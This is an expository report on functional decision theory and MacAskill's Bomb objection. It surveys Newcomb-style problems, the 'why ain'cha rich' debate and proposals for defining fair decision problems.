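# Fair decision problems and the bomb case against functional decision theory

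## Three decision theories and the bomb case

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given what she believes and wants. Yudkowsky and Soares, two researchers at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced a fairly new theory, functional decision theory (FDT), in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). They hold that FDT appears to beat the two standard theories in every "fair" problem, meaning roughly one whose outcome depends on what the agent does and not on how she came to do it. The philosopher William MacAskill replied in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) with a case he calls Bomb, in which an agent who follows FDT takes a box that she can see will kill her.

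### What each theory asks

FDT's two rivals are causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), and the three have a good deal in common. Each tells the agent to maximise expected utility. For every act open to her she lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, and adds up the products; then she takes the act with the highest total. In symbols, with U for how much she values an outcome o:

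EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o)

To evaluate an act she has not yet chosen, an agent must ask what would happen if she chose it. The three theories interpret this "if" differently: they disagree about how much else in the world she should imagine changing along with the act.

An agent who follows EDT chooses the act she would be happiest to learn she had taken. P(o if a) is therefore the ordinary conditional probability of the outcome given the act. Every correlation between her act and the rest of the world counts, whatever explains it.

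Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act that would cause the best outcome. To evaluate an act, she imagines changing it and everything causally downstream of it while holding the rest of the world fixed. Correlations between her act and things it does not cause therefore do not affect her evaluation.

An FDT agent regards her reasoning as computing a mathematical function that takes her beliefs, goals and observations as input and gives an act as output. She asks which output would lead to the best outcome, imagining that the output changes everywhere the function is computed, in her own head or elsewhere. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), the other main statement of the theory, sums this up as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action."

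Functional decision theory relies on subjunctive dependence, which Yudkowsky and Soares explain with two calculators. If two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both compute 6288 + 1048, someone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure of what the other shows, although no signal passes between them. The displays are subjunctively dependent because both depend on the same sum, and if (impossibly) the sum came to something else, both would differ. If both calculators happen to be pink, however, their colours merely correlate, since one would still be pink if the other's owner had bought a green model. On this account, causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, when a scribe copies down a calculator's answer, what the scribe writes also depends on the sum, by way of the display. Subjunctive dependence can also be imperfect. A stray cosmic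 ray might flip a digit in one machine, so the inference from one display to the other is less than certain but still useful.

FDT treats a predictor who models the agent's reasoning as running the same computation as the agent, so the earlier prediction and the agent's later choice are both outputs of that computation.

A function has only one output for a given input, so an FDT agent who imagines a different output is imagining something logically impossible, and nobody has a satisfactory general account of how to reason about impossible suppositions. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. MacAskill goes further, saying that without such an account FDT is less a new theory than "a promissory note". He also doubts that there is any fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. These objections are serious, but Bomb does not depend on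 them, because its predictor simulates the agent, which is about as favourable a setting for subjunctive dependence as possible.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in box B if and only if they predicted that the agent would leave box A behind. The predictor has gone, and the contents of box B are now fixed. Should the agent take both boxes, or only box B?

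An agent who follows EDT takes only box B. Given that she does, the box is 99% likely to be full, so her expected payoff is $990,000. Given that she takes both boxes, she has a 1% chance of $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of $1,000, for an expected payoff of $11,000.

A follower of CDT takes both boxes because nothing she does now can change what is in box B. If p is her probability that box B is full, then taking only box B is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more for any p. But the predictor can follow this argument too, so she usually finds box B empty and gets $1,000.

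FDT agrees with EDT here and reaches the same two figures by different reasoning. If the agent's decision function gave the output "take both", the predictor's model of that function would very probably have given it too, and box B would be empty. If the output were "take only box B", the box would very probably be full. The agent therefore takes only box B. When she imagines her decision being different, she also imagines an accurate model of it being different, which doesn't require any influence backwards in time.

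EDT and FDT agree about Newcomb's problem but differ on another old case. Imagine a world where smoking is harmless, but an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them lung cancer 99% of the time. The simple version of EDT tells the agent not to smoke, since smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. CDT and FDT both tell her to smoke. The lesion does not compute her decision function, and whether she has it does not depend on that function's output. Yudkowsky and Soares think the case is badly confused and include it mainly for its place in the literature, but it shows that FDT distinguishes what depends on the agent's decision function from what is merely correlated with her choice. Levinstein and Soares apply the same distinction to Newcomb's problem. If the agent knows that the predictor went only by her eye colour, the prediction does not depend on her decision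 function, and FDT tells her to take both boxes.

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor has put the million in box B only if it predicted that she would leave box A behind when she saw both boxes full. An agent who follows CDT or EDT and sees the million takes both boxes, because that is certain to get her an extra $1,000, while one who follows FDT takes only box B.

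The reason for that last verdict is important for Bomb. Followers of CDT and EDT update on what they see. Once such an agent sees the million, she gives no weight to the possibility that box B is empty when she compares her acts. A follower of FDT treats the sight of the million as an input to her decision function and evaluates the function's output on that input. If the output were "take both", the predictor would very probably have foreseen it and left the box empty, and she would very probably never have seen a full box. So she counts this course of events against taking both boxes, even though she can see that it did not happen. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this. They add that they would prefer to have the agent choose a whole policy, a rule that gives an act for each thing she might observe, though the two formulations agree in the problems they discuss.

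### Bomb

In MacAskill's case the agent faces two open boxes, Left and Right, and must take one. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will certainly burn slowly to death. Right is empty and costs $100 to take.

A predictor, now long dead, predicted her choice by running a simulation of her. The predictor was to put a bomb in Left if the prediction was that she would take Right. If the prediction was Left, then Left would be empty, like Right, and taking it would cost nothing. The predictor's error rate is 1 in a trillion trillion. The predictor left a note saying that the prediction was Right and that there is therefore a bomb in Left.

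MacAskill then rules out the usual replies by making the agent the last person in the universe. She has a happy life, but she will never meet another agent, and no one will have predicted any of her later choices. She therefore has no reputation to protect, and any reason to take Left must come from this problem alone.

CDT and EDT both recommend taking Right, which costs the agent $100. CDT rejects Left because the bomb is in that box, so taking it would cause her death. EDT rejects Left because, given that the bomb is there, taking Left would be evidence that she is about to burn.

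FDT recommends taking Left. The predictor's simulation computed the same decision function that she now uses to respond to the note and the bomb. If that function's output here were "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have chosen Left too, so the predictor would have put no bomb there and she would have kept her $100. If it were "Right", she would have faced the bomb and paid $100 to avoid it. By the same reasoning, FDT recommends leaving the $1,000 behind in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem.

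That argument depends on what the simulated agent saw, which MacAskill does not specify. A commenter under his post pointed out that if the simulated agent saw an empty Left box, it would have taken Left, so an agent who now sees a bomb must be in the one case in a trillion trillion where the predictor erred. She can then take Right. The commenter worked this out for updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT, and presumed that it also holds for FDT. Bomb is a problem for FDT only if the simulated agent also saw a bomb in Left, so the rest of this report assumes that it did.

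MacAskill objects that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain what state the world is in, and what each of her acts would yield, should choose the act that yields the most. He thinks any plausible decision theory must respect this principle, since an agent with no uncertainty doesn't need expected utility. One might object that nobody is ever entirely certain of an empirical fact, including facts about the note and the bomb. He replies that an agent's evidence has probability 1 for her, and that very similar principles would cover near-certainty anyway.

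FDT already violates Guaranteed Payoffs in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where the agent leaves behind $1,000 she could take. Few people are troubled by this, perhaps because she gets a million. Bomb raises the stakes and also puts the agent in a much rarer situation. Followers of FDT who look into box B normally find it full. A follower who sees a bomb in Left is facing an error the predictor almost never makes, and under FDT she should still act as she would have wanted to before the error.

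### How the dispute developed

Bomb sharpened an existing objection, and Yudkowsky and Soares had themselves supplied much of the material for it. They describe a blackmailer who threatens to set off a program that will do an agent $1,000,000 of damage unless she pays $1,000, and who makes this threat only after predicting that she will pay. If the blackmailer wrongly predicts payment with probability 0.0009, an agent who refuses to pay loses $900 on average and an agent who pays loses $1,000, so Fiona, who follows FDT in their examples, refuses. She does so even with the blackmail letter in her hand, when she knows that the blackmailer has predicted wrongly and that refusing will cost her $1,000,000, so MacAskill did not have to distort the theory to get his result.

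Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, made the same complaint in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), using a case with a smaller payment. An agent can escape ruin by paying a very reliable blackmailer $1, once, and she knows that nothing like this will ever happen to her again. FDT tells her not to pay. Schwarz calls that insane, but he concedes that it isn't much of an objection, because Yudkowsky and Soares would call paying irrational and neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. Schwarz had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and recommended major revisions and resubmission. The paper had already been through one round of revision, and the editors rejected it. He then published his report on his blog, which referees rarely do.

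MIRI's *New paper*, the announcement of *Functional Decision Theory*, explains that the paper was drafted before *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which grew out of material cut from it but was released first. Yudkowsky and Soares released *Functional Decision Theory* in 2017 and revised it in May 2018. MIRI's *November 2019 Newsletter* reported that *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted *Cheating Death in Damascus*, and the journal published it in May 2020. MacAskill posted his critique on 13 September 2019 on LessWrong, a forum where many people take FDT seriously, and apologized that it was sloppier than a philosophy paper should be. A hostile post of June 2026, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, still refers readers to MacAskill and Schwarz for a better-tempered case against the theory.

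If intuitions about cases cannot settle the matter, the natural next step is to compare how well the followers of each theory do. Yudkowsky and Soares restrict this comparison to fair problems, which raises two questions about Bomb. The first is whether Bomb is a fair problem, so that the death of an agent who takes the Left box counts against FDT. The second is whether FDT's defenders may restrict the comparison to fair problems at all.

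## Why the comparison was restricted to fair problems

The argument about fairness began with Newcomb's problem, decades before FDT. People who take only box B ("one-boxers") usually end up much richer than people who take both boxes ("two-boxers"). One-boxers asked why two-boxers weren't rich if they were so smart. Two-boxers answered that the predictor was rewarding irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares also judge theories by how well their followers do, so they had to respond to this objection, and they used the notion of a fair problem to do so.

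### The taunt and the reply

Ahmed and Price set out the taunt as an argument in 2012. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, repeats it in roughly this form:

1. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers win more on average than two-boxers.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. One-boxing therefore foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. CDT therefore commits its followers to the foreseeably worse option.

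Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to take one box. Two-boxers accept the first two steps of the argument, but they object to inferring the merit of an act from the average winnings of the people who choose it.

In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, Gibbard and Harper (1981, first published 1978) interpret "what would happen if she chose this act" causally, as CDT does. According to *Two-boxing is irrational*, on their reading it is false that an agent who is in fact going to take both boxes would get a million if she took only box B.

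The two-boxers' reply is clearest in Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). David Lewis was a two-boxer himself, and his argument has these steps:

1. When the agent chooses, the million is already in box B or it isn't, and her choice has no effect on which.
2. Two-boxers nearly always face an empty box B, so they have no million to turn down.
3. A two-boxer takes all the money in front of her, while a one-boxer leaves $1,000 behind.
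4. Two-boxers are therefore poorer because of what the predictor put in the boxes, and their poverty is no sign that they chose badly.

Lewis says the riches were "reserved for the irrational". He takes from Gibbard and Harper the moral that if a good predictor richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will be rich. He prefers to say "pre-rewarded", since the irrational choice does not cause the reward.

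James Joyce defended the same reply in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999). As Yudkowsky and Soares summarise it, the argument rests on an analogy with the smoking lesion. Refusing to smoke cannot remove the lesion, just as taking one box cannot fill that box, so both are irrational. They respond by imagining that a follower of CDT is offered two binding commitments. She would gladly commit to one-boxing before the predictor makes the prediction, since this would cause the predictor to fill the box. She would refuse to commit to not smoking, however early the offer came, because it would do nothing for her health. The cases therefore differ in some way that matters to her decisions, although this alone doesn't show that she should take one box when no commitment is on offer.

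Lewis did not think his reply should convince a one-boxer. He asked whether both sides could at least agree that a predictor can make irrational people rich, whatever rationality turns out to be, and concluded that they couldn't. Suppose a predictor announces that the million will be there only for people who make the choice EDT calls irrational. Let x be the agent's probability that the million is there if she takes one box, and y her probability that it is there if she takes both. The extra $1,000 is a thousandth of a million, so EDT favours two-boxing when x is less than y + 0.001. But then one-boxing is irrational and earns the million, so x is near 1 and y near 0, which contradicts the assumption. If x is greater than y + 0.001, two-boxing is irrational, so x is near 0 and y near 1, another contradiction. If x equals y + 0.001, neither choice is irrational and the predictor never pays,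 so x and y are both near 0 and cannot differ by 0.001.

The predictor makes a choice rational according to EDT by announcing a large reward for it. One-boxers can therefore consistently deny that anyone could foreseeably reward irrational choices, while two-boxers can consistently maintain that someone could, a situation Lewis called a standoff.

### Why some problems have to be left out

Lewis's proof covers a predictor who rewards a choice. A predictor might instead reward a way of choosing, for example by leaving a million for anyone who does not decide by EDT, whichever boxes they take. This scenario is consistent, and followers of EDT can know all about it in advance and still be unable to get the million without abandoning the theory. One can construct a similar problem for CDT, FDT or any other theory, so no theory's followers do best in every problem that someone could describe.

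One response would be to stop judging theories by success, but Greene (2013) argues against this in *Rationality and Success*. He thinks practical rationality is a kind of reliability, in that rational decisions reliably produce what we value, given what the agent believes. On the standard approach, philosophers start from intuitive axioms and look at the practical results afterwards. Greene complains that this commits them to expecting that rational agents will often do worse than they would if they were irrational. But he already excludes some failures by assessing decisions given the agent's beliefs, since an agent who loses money through a false belief may still have decided well. Anyone who judges theories by success has to say which other failures don't count.

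Yudkowsky and Soares consider a rule that tells an agent to choose whichever act comes first in the alphabet. The rule does badly in most problems, but its followers would do well if a reliable predictor rewarded the people who used it and punished everyone else. Nobody would conclude from this that we should choose alphabetically. A causal decision theorist can say that Newcomb's problem is rigged in the same way in favour of EDT and FDT.

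Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the alphabet predictor responds to how an agent reaches her decision, so it punishes someone who takes the same act for another reason. Newcomb's predictor considers only which boxes the agent will take. Someone who one-boxes out of superstition will find the million as reliably as a follower of FDT, provided she is as easy to predict. Newcomb's problem, they write, "doesn't punish rational agents; it punishes two-boxers". They grant that one might think an agent has no control over which decision procedure she runs, but they find it much harder to claim that she has no control over what she does.

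They also point to the theories' track records. The alphabet rule fails in most problems and EDT fails in the smoking lesion, so when either does well in an isolated case, it is reasonable to suspect that the case rewards irrationality. They don't think this suspicion is enough on its own to dismiss a new theory such as FDT. This is the weaker of their two arguments because it depends on FDT having no comparable failure, and MacAskill offers Bomb as one.

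### Equal opportunities

A two-boxer can agree that the predictor ignores her reasons and would have rewarded anyone who was going to take one box, and still complain that she never had a full box in front of her. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), Wells turns this complaint into a general condition on comparisons of success.

He begins with a case he calls Bluecomb. The boxes are as in Newcomb's problem, but the opaque one contains $1,000,000 only if a reliable observer who looked at the agent yesterday judged her eyes to be blue. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes only the opaque box every month and nearly always makes $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, takes both and nearly always makes $1,000. Blue ends up far richer, but she needlessly gives up $1,000 every month, while Green could not have done better.

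Wells thinks that one-boxers in Newcomb's problem are rich for the same reason that Blue is. Suppose the predictor scans the agent's brain and predicts one-boxing if and only if the agent has a neural property, E, which one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. The best explanation of the one-boxers' wealth is then that people with E often get a chance at the million and people without it rarely do.

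If E is only a marker that happens to accompany one-boxing, an agent without E who takes one box finds it empty, and the case is a second Bluecomb. FDT would recommend taking both boxes, as it does when the predictor goes by eye colour. If the scan instead detects the reasoning that produces her choice, the prediction depends on her decision function, and a follower of FDT has no reason to treat E as luck. This distinction makes no difference for Wells, because he defines an agent's circumstances causally, and her present act has no causal influence on the contents of the box in either version.

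According to Wells, comparing winnings shows who chose better only when the agents had an equal opportunity to succeed. His Coin Toss case meets this condition. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice, and the agent can buy the box for $3,000 or take it for free. People who buy it lose $2,000 on average, and people who take it for free gain $1,000. The coin gives both groups the check equally often, so the buyers did choose badly.

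Ahmed, who defends EDT, calls the two-boxers' appeal to missing opportunities the "opportunity defence". Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, attacks it with an example from the debate about free will. In a Frankfurt case, someone acts on her own decision while a hidden observer stands ready to force the same act on her if she is about to do anything else. Many philosophers say she had no opportunity to do otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who says so can't use the opportunity defence in Newcomb's problem. A two-boxer could avoid this conclusion by denying that the observer takes away the agent's opportunities, so the argument applies only to people who hold both views.

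### Wells's case against EDT

Wells then looks for a problem that gives everyone equal opportunities but in which EDT and CDT still recommend different choices. His Newcomb Coin Toss adds a predictor and a light to the coin toss above. After the coin determines what is in the box, the predictor predicts whether the agent will buy the box. If the box contains the check and the prediction is that she will take it for free, the predictor turns the light on. If the box contains the invoice and the prediction is that she will buy it, the predictor turns the light off. In the other two cases, the predictor tosses another fair coin to decide whether the light is on or off. The agent can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

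The table gives the average payoffs as a follower of EDT would calculate them if the predictor never erred.

| What she knows | Buy for $3,000 | Take for free |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Light on | gain $3,000 | gain $2,667 |
| Light off | lose $3,667 | lose $4,000 |
| Has not looked | lose $2,000 | gain $1,000 |

When the light is on, buying is evidence that the predictor foresaw buying. If the predictor did, the box must contain the check, because the light would be off if it contained the invoice. Taking the box for free leaves a one-in-three chance of the invoice. Similar reasoning favours buying when the light is off. A follower of EDT therefore knows that if she looks, she will buy whatever she sees and lose $2,000 on average. She pays the $2,000 fee to avoid looking, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. A follower of CDT looks, takes the box for free whatever the light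 shows, and gains $1,000 on average. Both had a 50% chance of a box containing the check, so Wells concludes that EDT gives irrational advice.

A follower of FDT does exactly as well as a follower of CDT in this case, because the agent's decision function does not affect the coin flip that determined what is in the box, and taking the box for free is $3,000 better however the coin landed.

Another of Wells's cases, Viewcomb, involves FDT without naming it. It is Newcomb's problem, except that the agent can look into the opaque box before choosing and has to pay if she wants to choose without looking. If the predictor is 90% reliable, a follower of EDT will pay up to $799,000 to avoid looking, because she would take both boxes once she had looked. Wells also imagines an "insane" theorist who looks and takes one box anyway. She ends up richest, which he attributes to the predictor's favour.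 When the box is full, her choice is the one FDT recommends, so Wells would dismiss FDT's earnings in such problems for the same reason.

One objection to the argument from Newcomb Coin Toss is that followers of EDT lose only because they can't bind themselves in advance to look and then take the box for free. Wells answers that followers of CDT can't bind themselves either and still do better, so this inability can't explain the difference.

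In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), Ahmed replies that Wells has not described any single decision problem in which Wells's claim is true. Ahmed finds four possible decision problems in the example and argues that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each. He also claims that in a different case, the opportunities are equal and followers of CDT end up worse off. As Weatherson explains the first charge, the two agents are in different situations when they decide whether to look, because one expects to use EDT afterwards and the other expects to use CDT, so they have different evidence about what will happen next.

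Weatherson answers this well by pointing out that one-boxers and two-boxers in the original problem also have different expectations, since the one-boxer thinks her box is probably full and the two-boxer thinks hers is probably empty. If that kind of difference makes a comparison unfair, nobody can use the "why ain'cha rich" argument against CDT in the problem for which one-boxers devised it.

Weatherson also gives a case that avoids Ahmed's objection. Chooser sees how a fair coin landed and says "Up" or "Down". Demon has not seen the coin but has predicted Chooser's whole strategy, and guesses heads or tails after hearing the move. If the coin landed heads, every theory recommends Up. If it landed tails, EDT recommends Down, so Demon can tell from the move how the coin landed, and a follower of EDT averages 42 units of utility. Someone who says Up however the coin lands leaves Demon to guess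 at random. She gets 400 when the coin lands heads and Demon guesses tails, and averages 127. At least one version of CDT, Dmitri Gallow's, recommends always saying Up.

If one replaces the 400 with any number between 0 and 60, followers of EDT do better on average than followers of Gallow's theory. Yet neither group considers that number when deciding what to do on tails, the only point where they disagree. Weatherson concludes that defenders of EDT can't coherently use the "why ain'cha rich" argument, since for almost any two theories, each does better than the other in some cases. He leaves open whether theories like Levinstein and Soares's can use it. A follower of FDT does consider the number, because what she would do on tails affects what Demon can learn on heads. She says Up on tails when the prize is 400 and Down when it is below 60. Weatherson thinks there are separate arguments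 against such theories, especially from cases where a generally reliable predictor is known to have made a mistake, as happens in Bomb.

### Trying to equalise the opportunities

If unequal opportunities spoil the comparison, perhaps we can correct for them. In *Riches and Rationality* (2021), Gallow explores this through a dialogue between a one-boxer, Erica, and a two-boxer, Chloe. Chloe reminds Erica of an earlier round with two transparent boxes, in which both women found the left box empty. Another player, Fred, saw $1,000,000 in his left box and took only that, leaving $1,000 behind. Erica thinks Fred chose badly, but he ended up richer than she did. Gallow credits this argument to Gibbard and Harper. Erica replies that Fred had different evidence and so faced a different choice. She now accepts that players must be alike in some respect before we can compare their winnings, and she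 and Chloe disagree only about which respect. Defenders of FDT don't need Erica's reply, because they think Fred chose well.

Chloe first proposes to judge each player over the series of boxes that player would expect to face. A two-boxer expects mostly empty boxes, and one-boxing would earn her $1,000 less each time. The proposal gives Chloe the verdict she wants in Newcomb's problem but fails in a game with two doors, where a predictor puts $100 behind the door it expects the player not to choose and is right 80% of the time. Whichever door a player chooses, the other would have earned her $80 on average instead of $20, so the proposal makes both choices irrational.

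She then tries comparing strategies that choose each door with some probability, while keeping fixed how often the money is behind each door. But another strategy could face the same distribution of money only if the predictor were worse at predicting it, so the comparison would be between a predictable player and an unpredictable one. Treating both as unpredictable doesn't help, because they aren't, and the result doesn't show what they would actually earn.

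Chloe finally gives up on equalising and counts only how much more a player's choice earns than the alternative would have. Two-boxing adds $1,000 and one-boxing loses $1,000, however much the predictor provided. This proposal has a problem too. In another game, envelope Y always contains $20, and envelope X contains $100 if the predictor expected the player to take Y and is otherwise empty. The predictor is right 90% of the time. Taking X earns $10 on average, which is $10 less than Y would have earned. Taking Y earns $20, but X would have earned that player $90 on average, so she gives up $70. Erica finds it silly that Chloe must therefore take X and end up poorer.

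Erica says that she gave up the thousand to get the million. Chloe answers that the million was there whether or not she did. Erica agrees that her choice didn't cause the million to be there, but she thinks it is enough that her choice was evidence for it. Even if the two agreed that players' situations must match except for their choices and whatever those choices make a difference to, they would still disagree about what a choice makes a difference to, which is the question that divides EDT from CDT.

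### The same rules and the same options

A problem can be fair in two senses. The same rules might apply to everyone, so that agents who behave alike face the same chances, whatever theory led them to behave that way. Or everyone might have the same options when they choose. Schwarz imagines a dinner that is unfair in both senses. Guests with a record of endorsing CDT choose from a five-star menu, and guests with a record of endorsing EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. Wells's original Coin Toss is fair in both senses. In Newcomb's problem the rules are the same for everyone, but one-boxers and two-boxers usually have different options because the contents of their boxes differ.

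For a fair comparison, Yudkowsky and Soares require only that the agents face the same rules. This excludes the alphabet predictor and keeps Newcomb's problem, but it doesn't answer Wells, who also requires that the agents have the same options, judged by what each agent can cause. In Bomb, his requirement raises the question of whether we can fairly compare an agent who sees a live bomb in Left with one who finds Left empty.

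## What makes a decision problem fair

Yudkowsky and Soares want all agents to face the same rules, but they define fair problems only informally. In a fair problem, the agent has accurate beliefs, and her outcome depends only on her "behavior in the dilemma at hand". They haven't managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory. They think one theory may do at least as well as all others in fair problems, if someone can formalise fairness satisfactorily.

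### The clauses of the definition

The requirement of accurate beliefs excludes problems in which someone deceives the agent. Suppose a trickster tells her that a predictor with a 99% record filled the boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he actually tossed a fair coin to decide whether to put the million in box B. A follower of FDT takes only box B and wins $500,000 on average, while a follower of CDT takes both boxes and wins $501,000 on average. FDT does worse here because the agent's belief is false, and a different lie could make followers of CDT do worse.

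Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain the word "accurate", and Schwarz put two question marks after it when he quoted the definition. Presumably it means that the agent knows how the problem works and that her probabilities match the real chances. It can't mean that she knows every relevant fact, since in Newcomb's problem she doesn't know what is in box B. On this reading, an agent who was 99% sure of finding a million could have had accurate beliefs even if she found nothing. A predictor's mistake therefore doesn't violate this clause if the agent knew how likely the mistake was.

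The clause also does not excuse all of CDT's losses. Yudkowsky and Soares describe Carl, a CDT follower who knows that Death has perfectly predicted whether he will be in Damascus or Aleppo and will meet him there. Carl can pay $1 for a truly random coin, which he knows would give him a 50% chance of survival, but he declines. When he evaluates his options, he imagines changing his own location while Death's stays the same. Under that assumption, at least one of the cities already gives him a 50% chance or better without the coin. Carl's beliefs about the facts are correct, so Yudkowsky and Soares blame the way he evaluates his options.

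The outcome must also depend on the agent's behaviour and not on the reasoning behind it. If a predictor scanned Carl's brain, found that he followed CDT and punished him for it, Yudkowsky and Soares would agree that this was unfair.

In the version of the paper that Schwarz refereed, the outcome depends on the agent's "actual and counterfactual behavior". The public version has only "behavior", which leaves unclear whether this includes what the agent would have done in circumstances that never arose. The difference matters in problems where the agent observes something before she chooses. For example, suppose a blackmailer threatens only people who she predicts will pay. An agent who would refuse usually receives no letter, so she never actually refuses anything, but escapes the threat because of what she would have done if a letter had come. A LessWrong user called dxu, whom a reader quotes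 under Schwarz's report, describes such problems as ones "where the outcome depends on something that never actually happens".

If only actual behaviour counted, the blackmail problem would be unfair. So would the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where an agent who finds box B empty usually finds it empty because of what she would have done if it had been full. Yudkowsky and Soares count both problems among FDT's successes, so they need the broader sense of "behaviour", even though the public version doesn't state it explicitly.

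Once counterfactual behaviour counts, the words "in the dilemma at hand" become important. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to anyone she predicts would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. She rewards behaviour, regardless of the reasoning behind it. But the recipients aren't facing Newcomb's problem, and nothing they do in their actual situation affects whether they get the money. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same standard when it helps CDT, and don't fault the theory because its followers would lose in a game that punished people for a sensible choice in some other problem.

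This exclusion depends on where one problem ends and another begins. Suppose the agent knows from the start that she will meet this mind reader, who never errs, and then face Newcomb's problem. If we treat the two encounters as one problem, the mind reader's prize is fair, although it is unfair on its own. Taking both boxes earns $1,000,000 from the mind reader and $11,000 on average from the boxes, for a total of $1,011,000. Taking only box B earns $990,000 on average. A follower of FDT would therefore take both boxes and do as well as anyone.

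### Acts, policies and decision procedures

"Behaviour" can mean either the act an agent performs or her policy. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) defines a policy as a map from observations to acts, so it also covers observations the agent never makes. Her decision procedure is how she arrives at the policy, for instance by following CDT.

We write an agent's average winnings as u(a) if they depend only on her act a, as u(π) if they depend on her policy π, and as u(A) if they also depend on her decision procedure A. The table places four problems on this scale.

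| Problem | What average winnings depend on | Written as |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wells's original Coin Toss | The act | u(a) |
| Newcomb's problem | The policy, which covers one observation | u(π) |
| Transparent Newcomb's problem | The policy, which covers two observations | u(π) |
| A scan that punishes followers of CDT | The procedure | u(A) |

In Coin Toss, an agent who buys the box loses $2,000 on average, whether she buys it on purpose or by accident, and no matter what anyone expected her to do. Most everyday choices are like this.

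In Newcomb's problem, it matters whether we write u(a) or u(π), even though the agent's policy consists of a single act because she always sees the same thing before choosing, a closed box B. The predictor responds to what the agent is set to do, before she does anything. Suppose an agent has settled on taking only box B, but she stumbles and picks up both. The predictor foresaw her decision but not the stumble, so she almost certainly finds box B full and leaves with $1,001,000. A committed two-boxer who performs the same act usually leaves with $1,000.

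In the transparent version, the agent may see box B full or empty, so there are four policies. If the predictor is right 99% of the time about what the agent would do after seeing both boxes full, the average winnings are as follows.

| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Average winnings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take only B | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take only B | Take only B | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
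| Take both | Take only B | $10,010 |

The best policy is to leave the $1,000 behind when box B is full and take it when box B is empty. A table of acts cannot show this. Two agents who both find box B empty and take both boxes perform the same act and win the same $1,000, but one may have a policy worth $990,010 and the other a policy worth $11,000.

With the scan, even an agent's policy doesn't determine its payoff. Someone who follows CDT and someone who takes both boxes out of habit may do the same thing in every circumstance, but only the follower of CDT is punished.

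An agent's procedure determines her policy in a given problem, and her policy together with what she observes determines her act. Different procedures can lead to the same policy, and different policies can lead to the same act on a particular occasion. A problem is fair, in the sense Yudkowsky and Soares need, if the procedure affects the outcome only through the policy.

### The same-policy test

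Yudkowsky and Soares give no formal definition, but we can reconstruct one from their examples. Let π_A be the policy that procedure A produces in a given problem, and let P(o | A) be the chance of outcome o for an agent who uses A. The problem passes the same-policy test if, for any two procedures A and A′,

if π_A = π_A′, then P(o | A) = P(o | A′) for every outcome o.

In a fair problem, any two agents with the same policy face the same chances of each outcome. This condition ensures that the outcome depends only on behaviour in that problem. Fairness also requires that the agents have accurate beliefs, which the condition doesn't guarantee, since a trickster could lie to everyone and still treat them alike.

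The test compares agents' chances, not their actual winnings. Two one-boxers with the same 99% chance of a million may leave with different amounts because the predictor was wrong about one of them, which doesn't show that the problem is unfair. Equal winnings don't prove that a problem is fair, either. Suppose a predictor fills box B only for left-handed people who will take one box, and everyone who has played so far has been left-handed. Every one-boxer may have done equally well, but a right-handed one-boxer would find the box empty. The test therefore applies to the rules of the problem and to every agent who could face it.

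In a fair problem, the predictor must also be equally good at predicting everyone with the same policy. Derek Parfit imagined a driver who comes across someone stranded in the desert and rescues him only if she believes his promise to pay her afterwards. If she judges by faces, she may leave an honest person who blushes easily to die but rescue an equally honest person with a calm expression. This version of the problem is unfair because the two people have the same policy but different chances of rescue. Real predictors would probably always fall short of this ideal to some extent, so a comparison of decision theories in real life would have to allow for people who are harder to read.

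Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem raises a question about what counts as a policy. In his version, the predictor leaves box B empty if she expects the agent to choose at random. An agent who tosses a coin and then takes only box B will therefore usually find it empty, unlike an agent who decided on box B by reasoning. If policies can include probabilities, such as taking only box B half the time, the two agents have different policies and the problem can count as fair. If policies can include only definite acts, the coin tosser has no policy until the coin lands, and the problem treats her differently because of how she decides. Allowing probabilities seems better, because choosing at random is something an agent does, and others can observe it over many trials.

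If a problem passes the test, average winnings depend only on policy among agents who value outcomes in the same way. If there are finitely many policies, at least one, π*, earns the highest average. An agent with policy π* then does at least as well on average as any other agent, whatever procedures the others use. A theory that recommends π* in every problem that passes therefore can't be beaten on average in any of them.

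This is nearly the result that Yudkowsky and Soares want, but it concerns any theory that picks the best policy. To apply it to FDT, one must also show that FDT picks that policy. An FDT agent may misjudge what else would change if her decision function gave a different output, and could then choose a policy that earns less than π*. The result therefore supports FDT only in problems where it is clear what depends on the agent's decision function.

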